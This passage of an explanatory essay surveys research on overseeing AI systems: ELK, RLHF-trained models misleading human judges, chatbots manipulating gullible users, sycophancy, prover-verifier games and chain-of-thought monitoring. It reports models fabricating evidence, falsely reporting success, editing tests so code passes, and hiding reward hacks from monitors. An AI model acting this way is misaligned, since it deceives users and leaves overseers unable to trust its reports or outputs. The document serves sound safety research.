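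To predict that video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they were confident of the answer, and hope it also answered truthfully in cases they couldn't follow.

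Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The first, called the direct translator, puts what the system has worked out into terms people understand. The second, called the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree as long as people know the truth. But if the system makes the camera show a diamond that is gone, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

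The same thing could happen if a developer trained the installer to answer "Did a CUDA installation fail?" When errors appear in the log, both kinds of reporter answer correctly. After a hidden failure, the translator answers yes, but the simulator answers no if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is only 20%. If the rater was fooled anywhere in the training data and marked the wrong answer as correct, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces her mistake.

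One proposal in a later contest for solutions was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend closely on the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that defeats this approach. It works out every situation a person would consider possible given the video, then picks one using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers, so its answers vary with that state but are no more truthful.

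These arguments show only that a training method could produce a simulator. Some evidence suggests that models contain knowledge their answers don't reflect. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers read correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its written answers were wrong. It proposes training a second persona within the model to report the model's knowledge.

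In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model during training how reliable the evaluator is for each example. After training, they tell it that the evaluator is highly reliable, hoping it will then aim for the truth. In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Training rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested it with a label it had never seen in training, which described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. It was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without labels. However, the method failed in three of the nine training runs.

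This suggests that a model can sometimes learn to separate the truth from what a flawed evaluator rewards. But Harris and colleagues knew exactly how flawed their evaluator was, because they had written the reward, and they could check every sum. A rater who doesn't know that the installer discards error messages would not know which label to use.

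## Language models that became more convincing without becoming more accurate

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. They used an early form of RLHF in which people compared pairs of short video clips (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017). This worked well when people could see what mattered. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. But the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. In Lang and colleagues' terms, it had a high apparent return but a low true return. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

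A mistake in a long argument or a computer program is harder to make visible than a gap between a hand and an object. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training language models on ratings would also make them more convincing without making them more accurate.

### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues chose tasks for which they had the correct answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model reads a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for that answer. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

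The researchers first trained two small models, each with 7 billion parameters, to imitate good examples, and then applied RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The task-specific reward imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments on this kind of question. The general reward imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

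Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The results of this rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

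In the main experiment, 35 experienced readers judged answers about a passage, and 10 students who knew Python judged programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs produced before and after RLHF for 250 questions, without knowing which were which, and was paid more for correct verdicts.

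### More approval, more mistakes

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but the judges approved of their work more often and made more mistakes.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
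| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The increases in the paper's summary, 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, are in percentage points. In relative terms, judges accepted wrong answers 50% to 60% more often. With the task-specific reward, they made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

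The judges spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain why they did worse. The decline was also widespread, affecting between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting.

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence was more plausible. One judge who was shown made-up figures wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

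Before RLHF, incorrect programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before. Programs written after RLHF also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges found them hard to read and relied more on tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled judges much less.

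### Why a lie detector failed

If people can't spot the errors, a developer might look for signs of them inside the model. Earlier researchers had built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger. Given one flawed program and one sound one, the probe picked out the flawed one 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues adapted and tuned the probe for their own models, but it did little better than guessing.

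Wen and colleagues conclude that deception that emerges by accident can differ from deception that someone plants. A likely reason is that a trigger switches the sleeper agent between two modes, which gives a probe a clear internal difference to detect. The team's RLHF-trained models had no such trigger. They wrote right and wrong answers in pursuit of the same reward, and may not have represented the wrong ones as wrong. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but if it is correct, even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs would not expose the errors.

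### What survives re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and found problems in its code. The training program cut off each story after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were not given any of the story. When they reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

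They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, giving both the model and its reward model the whole story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the story. They also report that this model showed no reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. But a model can meet that standard and still learn to argue more persuasively for its guesses. Only human judges could have shown whether this one did, and the re-examination didn't include any.

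Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that shortened texts are common in practice because many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The original paper doesn't discuss this choice, although its appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them.

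The human results are still valid, since real judges did accept more wrong answers after RLHF. But the reading model could rarely work out the right answer, and its reward model couldn't recognize one, so training could do little except make the arguments sound more convincing. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a grader can't check the facts, as in the software installer example. It is weak evidence about RLHF in which the model and the grader both have the facts.

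The programming result is less affected because the reward came from running real tests and about two-thirds of the problem descriptions fitted within the limit. However, the model's programs also had to fit into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Nobody has yet published a corrected version of this experiment or of the reading experiment with the task-specific reward.

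### Telling susceptible users apart

Wen and colleagues' models had no information about who would judge them, so they could learn only what worked on judges in general. A chatbot trained on its own users' reactions can also learn what works on particular users, because a conversation reveals a lot about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to play the users. Each user gave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the results.

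In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some users, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot received a short description of each user, which hinted that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions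 didn't mention gullibility, so other differences between the users were enough for it to tell them apart.

The chatbot had in effect acquired an observer model that nobody wrote, detailed enough to distinguish one kind of observer from another. Independent users got good advice, but they would be wrong to assume that everyone did. A small audit would not reliably find the problem either. With 2% of users affected, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

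The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the researchers had the trained therapist chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

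No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance which users would reward bad advice. The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a small group of such users, but it can't show how many real users are like them.

### Flattery in released models

A few months later, an update to GPT-4o caused a similar problem on a large scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the 25 April 2025 update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

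Before its release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. User ratings had hidden the problem because the flattery was part of what the users were rating.

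Flattery is still common. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports on a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, questions from people seeking personal advice. Human respondents told the person they had done the right thing 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. In about 2,000 cases from an online forum where most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

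The Stanford researchers also ran an experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering model, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize, but they trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. A company that trained on these people's ratings would therefore reward the model that gave worse advice.

The study doesn't establish that approval-based training caused the flattery, and it predates the newest models. But the problem doesn't seem to be fading. According to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, another Stanford study tracked known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared within an average of 16 months of being first described, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. But three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

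### Persuasion and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of optimizing a language model to change people's minds. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

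With openly available Llama models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything it changed, so these differences can't be attributed to any particular reward.

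In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted how persuasive it was, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. Rewarding persuasion can thus make a model less truthful even if false claims don't help it persuade.

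### When approval makes a model agree

Training on approval doesn't always increase flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Suppose a user states something false, and a model agrees with a share p of the time and corrects the user otherwise. In a simple case, every agreeing answer earns the reward a and every correction earns c. After training with strength β, the share of agreeing answers becomes

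p × e^(βa) / (p × e^(βa) + (1 − p) × e^(βc)).

If the model agrees 20% of the time at first, and agreement earns a reward of 1 while corrections earn 0, training raises the share of answers that agree to about 40% with β = 1 and 65% with β = 2. If the rewards are reversed, the share falls to 8% with β = 1. Training increases the share of whichever kind of answer earns more reward, so the result depends on how raters respond to being contradicted or to seeing somebody else contradicted.

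Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions that included such a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Over the whole set, a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before RLHF.

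One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep agreement at 20%. But this would require a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as leaving something out. Under strong optimization, a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Developers could also change who rates the answers. A user who asks a question based on a misconception may prefer an answer that shares it, while an independent rater is less likely to believe it. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect models trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts to be more sycophantic than models trained on independent ratings, but they have not tested this. An independent rater could still favour the answer that seems kinder to the user.

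## Solutions and reasoning written to be readable

Training a model only to be right can make its work hard to check, just as training a model to win approval made its mistakes harder for Wen and colleagues' judges to spot. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much better at the problems, but it began solving each one in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

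OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports a study in which 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but with later ones they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions readable enough that people would accept correct ones and not be fooled by wrong ones that look similar.

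### A game between a prover and a verifier

Their method uses two models. The prover is large and writes solutions. The verifier, built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions tell it to be either helpful or "sneaky". Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
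2. They train the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that score highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that score highly.
3. They add the new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data. The next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

A program calculates the reward by comparing several solutions to the same problem. If a solution scores above their average, the prover gains the difference when the solution fits its role (correct for a helpful prover, wrong for a sneaky one) and loses the same amount when it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1. Suppose four solutions score 4, 3, 1 and 0, averaging 2, and only the first is wrong. A helpful prover gets −2 for the first, 1 for the second and −1 for each of the others. A sneaky prover gets 2 for the first and −1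 for each of the rest. The helpful prover gets −1 even for a correct solution if the verifier doesn't score it above average, so it has to write in a way that the verifier, a much weaker model, can follow.

OpenAI's examples show how the sneaky solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gave Shawna's age as 9, but then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. One from the third round made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75, with no arithmetic errors.

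Over the training rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and with fewer mistakes. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model rewarded for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the prover and 80% for the other model in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

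The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

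### Why convincing solutions stayed correct

In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the reward model had no access to the story, so a well-argued wrong answer could score as well as a right one. Here, a program checks every final answer against a known one, and the helpful prover is never rewarded for a convincing wrong answer.

Training on known answers alone would not make the verifier reliable, because it might learn to recognize a confident tone or a tidy layout that usually goes with correct solutions. The sneaky prover learns to exploit such weaknesses. If a tidy layout convinces the verifier, the prover lays out its wrong solutions tidily, and the next verifier has to rely on something else. The same model plays both prover roles, and the verifier has to tell their solutions apart, so the game tests whether an agent with a different intent would have looked different.

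Kirchner and colleagues prove that this works in an idealized version of the game, where the verifier moves first and the prover responds as well as possible. In any stable outcome, the helpful prover is always correct and convincing, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by submitting it, so the outcome would not be stable. The proof assumes that the prover can find any solution that exists, which real training does not guarantee.

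The researchers also tried the game without roles, rewarding a single prover only for the verifier's score. They ended each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then trained the next verifier on the prover's output. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions from later rounds. The result for people comes from a pilot with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. In the same pilot, people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the rounds went on.

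The method fails where nobody knows the answers. If a wrong proof convinced everyone, the researchers would label it correct. The helpful prover would then earn a reward for it, while the sneaky prover would lose points, because a proof labelled correct doesn't suit its role. Training would reward neither prover for exposing the mistake, and the next verifier would learn to accept it. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write checkable solutions to other problems, but they used only one set of easy maths problems and didn't test this.

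### Separating the solution from the explanation

The loss of accuracy may come from making the prover work out the answer in the same text that has to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to make its work readable, and training another to turn that work into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They first trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions. A faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer. It earned points for convincing the verifier if that answer was right and lost points if it was wrong. A sneaky translator was given the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the faithful translations got 56.9%. A single prover trained in the original way got 22.3%, although Kim and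 Lee note that it might have done better if it could have reasoned privately before writing its proof.

The translations were not tested on people, so nobody knows whether they were easier to check. A translation also shows only that an answer is correct, and the solver may have reached that answer in a different way. That is enough for someone who wants the right answer to a maths problem, but a supervisor would learn little from it about what the solver was trying to do.

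### Whether weaker models can use the reasoning of stronger ones

Nobody trained today's reasoning models in such a game, and most of their developers reward mainly the final answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful these models' chains of thought are to weaker models. They collected 84,396 chains from 12 openly available models working on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They then gave two small models steadily longer opening portions of a chain and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. A high average across these portions means the text helps throughout, rather than only giving the answer away at the end.

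The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, while OpenReasoning-32B solved 58% and ranked second. Across models and tasks, accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of −0.39. The exceptions include Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate models, which ranked first for usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1, which ranked third. The correlation between the 12 models' overall rankings for accuracy and usefulness was only about −0.17, so the results don't show that accurate models have to be hard to follow. Length mattered more than accuracy, and longer chains of thought tended to be more useful. The models that wrote most concisely often skipped steps that a weaker reader needed.

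Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether a chain of thought had led to a wrong answer. In maths, these monitors did better with models whose reasoning had scored well for usefulness. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of errors a monitor caught with the share of its alarms that were justified. With Kimi-K2, one monitor scored 0.93 on errors the researchers had planted and 0.80 on the model's own errors. With GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 0.83 on planted errors but only 0.47 on the model's own. On the science questions, the link between usefulness and monitor performance disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the monitors didn't know enough science to check the facts.

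Current training is unlikely to fix this by itself. Among correct answers, scores from three publicly available reward models had almost no relation to usefulness.

### Reasoning that reads like human thought

A chain of thought can also be readable merely because it sounds like a person thinking. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group built the planners for the rescue robot, considers this dangerous. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop describing such text as reasoning or thinking. Language models learn from human writing, so they produce phrases such as "wait a minute" and "aha". DeepSeek presented an "aha" in its R1 model's output as a sign of sudden insight. But the model has only added a word to its own input, whereas a person says "aha" after something has changed in their mind.

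An earlier version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, DeepSeek retrained it on carefully chosen English examples to make the text look more human, and its accuracy fell, with no measured improvement in whether the steps were valid.

Kambhampati and colleagues worry mainly about users who can't check the answer. In their experiment, people who saw a model's chain of thought, or a summary of it, trusted the answer more whether or not it was right, and were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Like a robot that takes the expected route whatever its goal, the text reassured people without helping them tell good answers from bad ones. The group concludes that trust should come from checking the solution itself.

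### Solving problems with the wrong reasoning

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the content of a chain of thought matters to the model by training small models to find paths through mazes. The chains of thought in the training data were records of the squares visited by A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the squares that seem to lie on the shortest route. A program could therefore check every step that a trained model wrote. Some models learned from 500,000 mazes with the correct records, and others from the same mazes with the records swapped at random, so that each maze came with the record for a different one.

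*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with artificial school maths problems, where a program can also check each step. The table shows how often the models in the two studies correctly answered the kinds of problem they had trained on.

| Reasoning in the training data | Mazes | Maths, up to 15 operations | Maths, exactly 15 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
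| Correct | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% |
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% |

In the mazes, irrelevant reasoning helped as much as correct reasoning, even though the models trained on swapped reasoning wrote no searches that were valid for the maze they were given. In maths, swapped reasoning was slightly worse than no reasoning. Models trained on it could still solve short problems, but on the longest ones they did little better than the roughly 15% a model would get by always answering zero.

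Partly scrambled reasoning was much less harmful. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the words and numbers in roughly the first tenth of each solution's sentences, the models still solved 98.5% of the 15-operation problems. With about the first third shuffled, they solved 74.9%, three times as many as without any reasoning. The partly scrambled solutions still helped the models, even though none would have passed as valid.

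Models trained only on correct reasoning usually produced valid steps on familiar problems. In the mazes, 97.7% of their correct answers came with a valid search. On maths problems with 15 operations, over 99% of correct answers came with valid reasoning. But with 23 operations, more than the models had seen in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid solutions contained no arithmetic or formatting errors, so a reader could find the fault only by checking the solution against the problem. But the checker is strict. If a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, it rejects a solution that adds the manatees where it should add the glands, even though the total is the same.

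Rewarding a model for correct answers can make those answers less likely to come with valid reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues further trained one of their maze models with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### What people find easy to follow

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps a model with what people like to read. They trained four small language models to answer questions about the timing of events, using four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's original text, summaries of it, explanations of it written afterwards, and short, correct steps generated by a program. Training on R1's original text produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's correct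 steps improved the models least.

They then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of reasoning, to rate five examples on a five-point scale. R1's text scored 3.46 for how well people could follow each step without confusion, while the correct steps scored 4.84. R1's text scored 4.65 for mental effort, where lower is better, and the correct steps scored 2.31. (The paper calls these figures medians, but they look like averages.) A larger write-up by the same researchers, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), also found that the reasoning people rated as easier to interpret didn't make models as accurate as the reasoning they rated as harder to interpret.

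These ratings measure how clear the text seemed. People can find a wrong argument clear, so Kirchner and colleagues used a better test when they asked judges to decide whether solutions were right. Still, the ratings suggest that when a company trains a model on the most effective reasoning and then shows that reasoning to users, the text suits the training but not the users.

### When a model has to write out its steps

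These texts may be useful for monitoring despite the reasons not to trust them. While a user wants to know whether the answer is right, a monitor looks for signs of misbehaviour, such as a note about deleting the tests, and may find them even in a text that leaves out or garbles much of how the model reached its answer.

In 2025, Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues argued that a chain of thought is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Emmons and colleagues hold that a chain of thought can be a rationalization or part of the computation, and that a monitor mainly needs it to reveal misbehaviour. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each word, so on a long task it has to write down intermediate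 results and read them back. To carry out a complicated sabotage, it would have to work out some of the plan in the text, where a monitor could see it. On a simple task, it could do the work without writing it down, so the text could be unrelated to that work.

The maths results fit this argument. Models could solve short problems while writing reasoning from other problems, but on 15-operation problems they needed text that was at least partly about the problem. The maze results are harder to reconcile with it. Models trained without a chain of thought solved only 10.0% of the mazes, while those trained with an irrelevant one solved 83.3%. Learning to write a long text evidently helped, but reading it would have told a monitor nothing about the path the model was about to take. The argument therefore holds only if the model depends on what the text means, and a drop in accuracy without the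 text isn't enough to show this. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* makes a broader objection in its title. But the maze models were tiny and trained on deliberately mismatched data, so they show what is possible rather than what large models usually do.

Text that matters to the model's answer may still not help a monitor. Li and colleagues had models look for security flaws in code. When they suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which suggests that the pattern played some part in the answer. They then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade the analyses, using the code, the chain of thought and the correct answer. For one model's analyses, the jury's grades were right 42% of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have been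 right 53% of the time. Across the analyses from three models, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. One analysis it accepted claimed that a hidden character would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy of some text, but the copying would have stopped at the same character, so the text would have fitted.

In the other case, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so reading the chain of thought may not have helped.

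Kirchner and colleagues prefer to leave the chain of thought alone and use a separate translator, partly because pressure on the reasoning itself, such as a reward for a monitor's approval, could teach a model to hide its intent. Kambhampati's group would let developers optimize the chain of thought purely for accuracy, even if it stopped being language. The text would then no longer give false reassurance, but a monitor would have nothing to read.

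## Rewarding a chain of thought that looks clean

If a monitor can spot reward hacking in a model's chain of thought, developers could also penalize the model during training whenever the monitor flags it. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested both uses of a monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first had GPT-4o monitor a more capable reasoning model during its training. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but it found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the researchers could count how many instances the monitor had caught. It caught 95% when it read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions, and 60% when it read only the actions.

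### Adding the verdict to the reward

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model to repair small programs so that all their tests passed. The instructions prohibited editing the tests, but the researchers deliberately left the model able to do so. To detect hacking, they restored the original tests and reran them. They counted a solution as a hack if it had passed before but now failed.

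When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model hacked more and more often. Its chain of thought usually revealed this. Halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every hack.

The researchers then trained a second model that earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. It produced more honest solutions than the first model and hacked less. But it still hacked at a substantial rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of the hacks.

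Training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought might first help and then backfire. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a hack always passes the tests. If only the tests count, hacking earns 1 point and honest work earns an average of 0.3, so training favours hacking. Now add a monitor that catches 95% of the hacks that the model reasons about openly, and give those hacks zero points. Open hacking then earns an average of only 0.05, so honest work becomes the better choice. But a hack preceded by reasoning that doesn't reveal it still earns close to 1 point, so training reinforces it once the model happens to produce one.

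Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished solutions, giving each model up to 32 attempts to produce one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor produced honest solutions more often than the model trained without it, and hacks no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of hacks among its accepted solutions began to rise rapidly, while hacks remained rare among the other model's. By the middle of training, the other model often failed to get any solution accepted in 32 attempts, which is inconvenient but at least alerts the developer to a problem.

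The monitor in this experiment saw only the chain of thought, so it missed hacks that anyone looking at the edited tests would have noticed. But Baker and colleagues expect models to get better at complicated hacks without reasoning about them in the text. They recommend not applying strong optimization pressure to the chain of thought, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or costs more to run, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax".

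### Rewards that conflict and rewards that don't

Not every reward on a chain of thought has this effect. In 2026, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner and colleagues studied when such rewards are safe. According to Zhou and Tao (2026) in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Kaufmann's group distinguishes rewards that are aligned with the outcome reward, unrelated to it ("orthogonal") or in conflict with it.

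In a coding task, for example, a reward for writing out intermediate steps is aligned with the task reward if those steps help the model pass the tests. A reward for British spelling is unrelated, because spelling doesn't affect what the model has to work out. A penalty for reasoning about hacks conflicts with the task reward if hacks pass the tests. If hacks couldn't pass, the penalty would do little harm. In experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues, conflicting rewards could stop a model from discussing an unwanted behaviour without stopping the behaviour.

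Rewards for brevity are harder to classify. Developers use them because long chains of thought are expensive, but a shorter one may leave out information a monitor needs. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks. An earlier study by Matt MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of rewarding brevity on three small reasoning models. They gave the models questions containing a cue that might sway the answer, then checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the cue had changed the answer. They scored monitorability from 0 to 1, combining the share of swayed answers the monitor caught with the share of other answers it correctly cleared.

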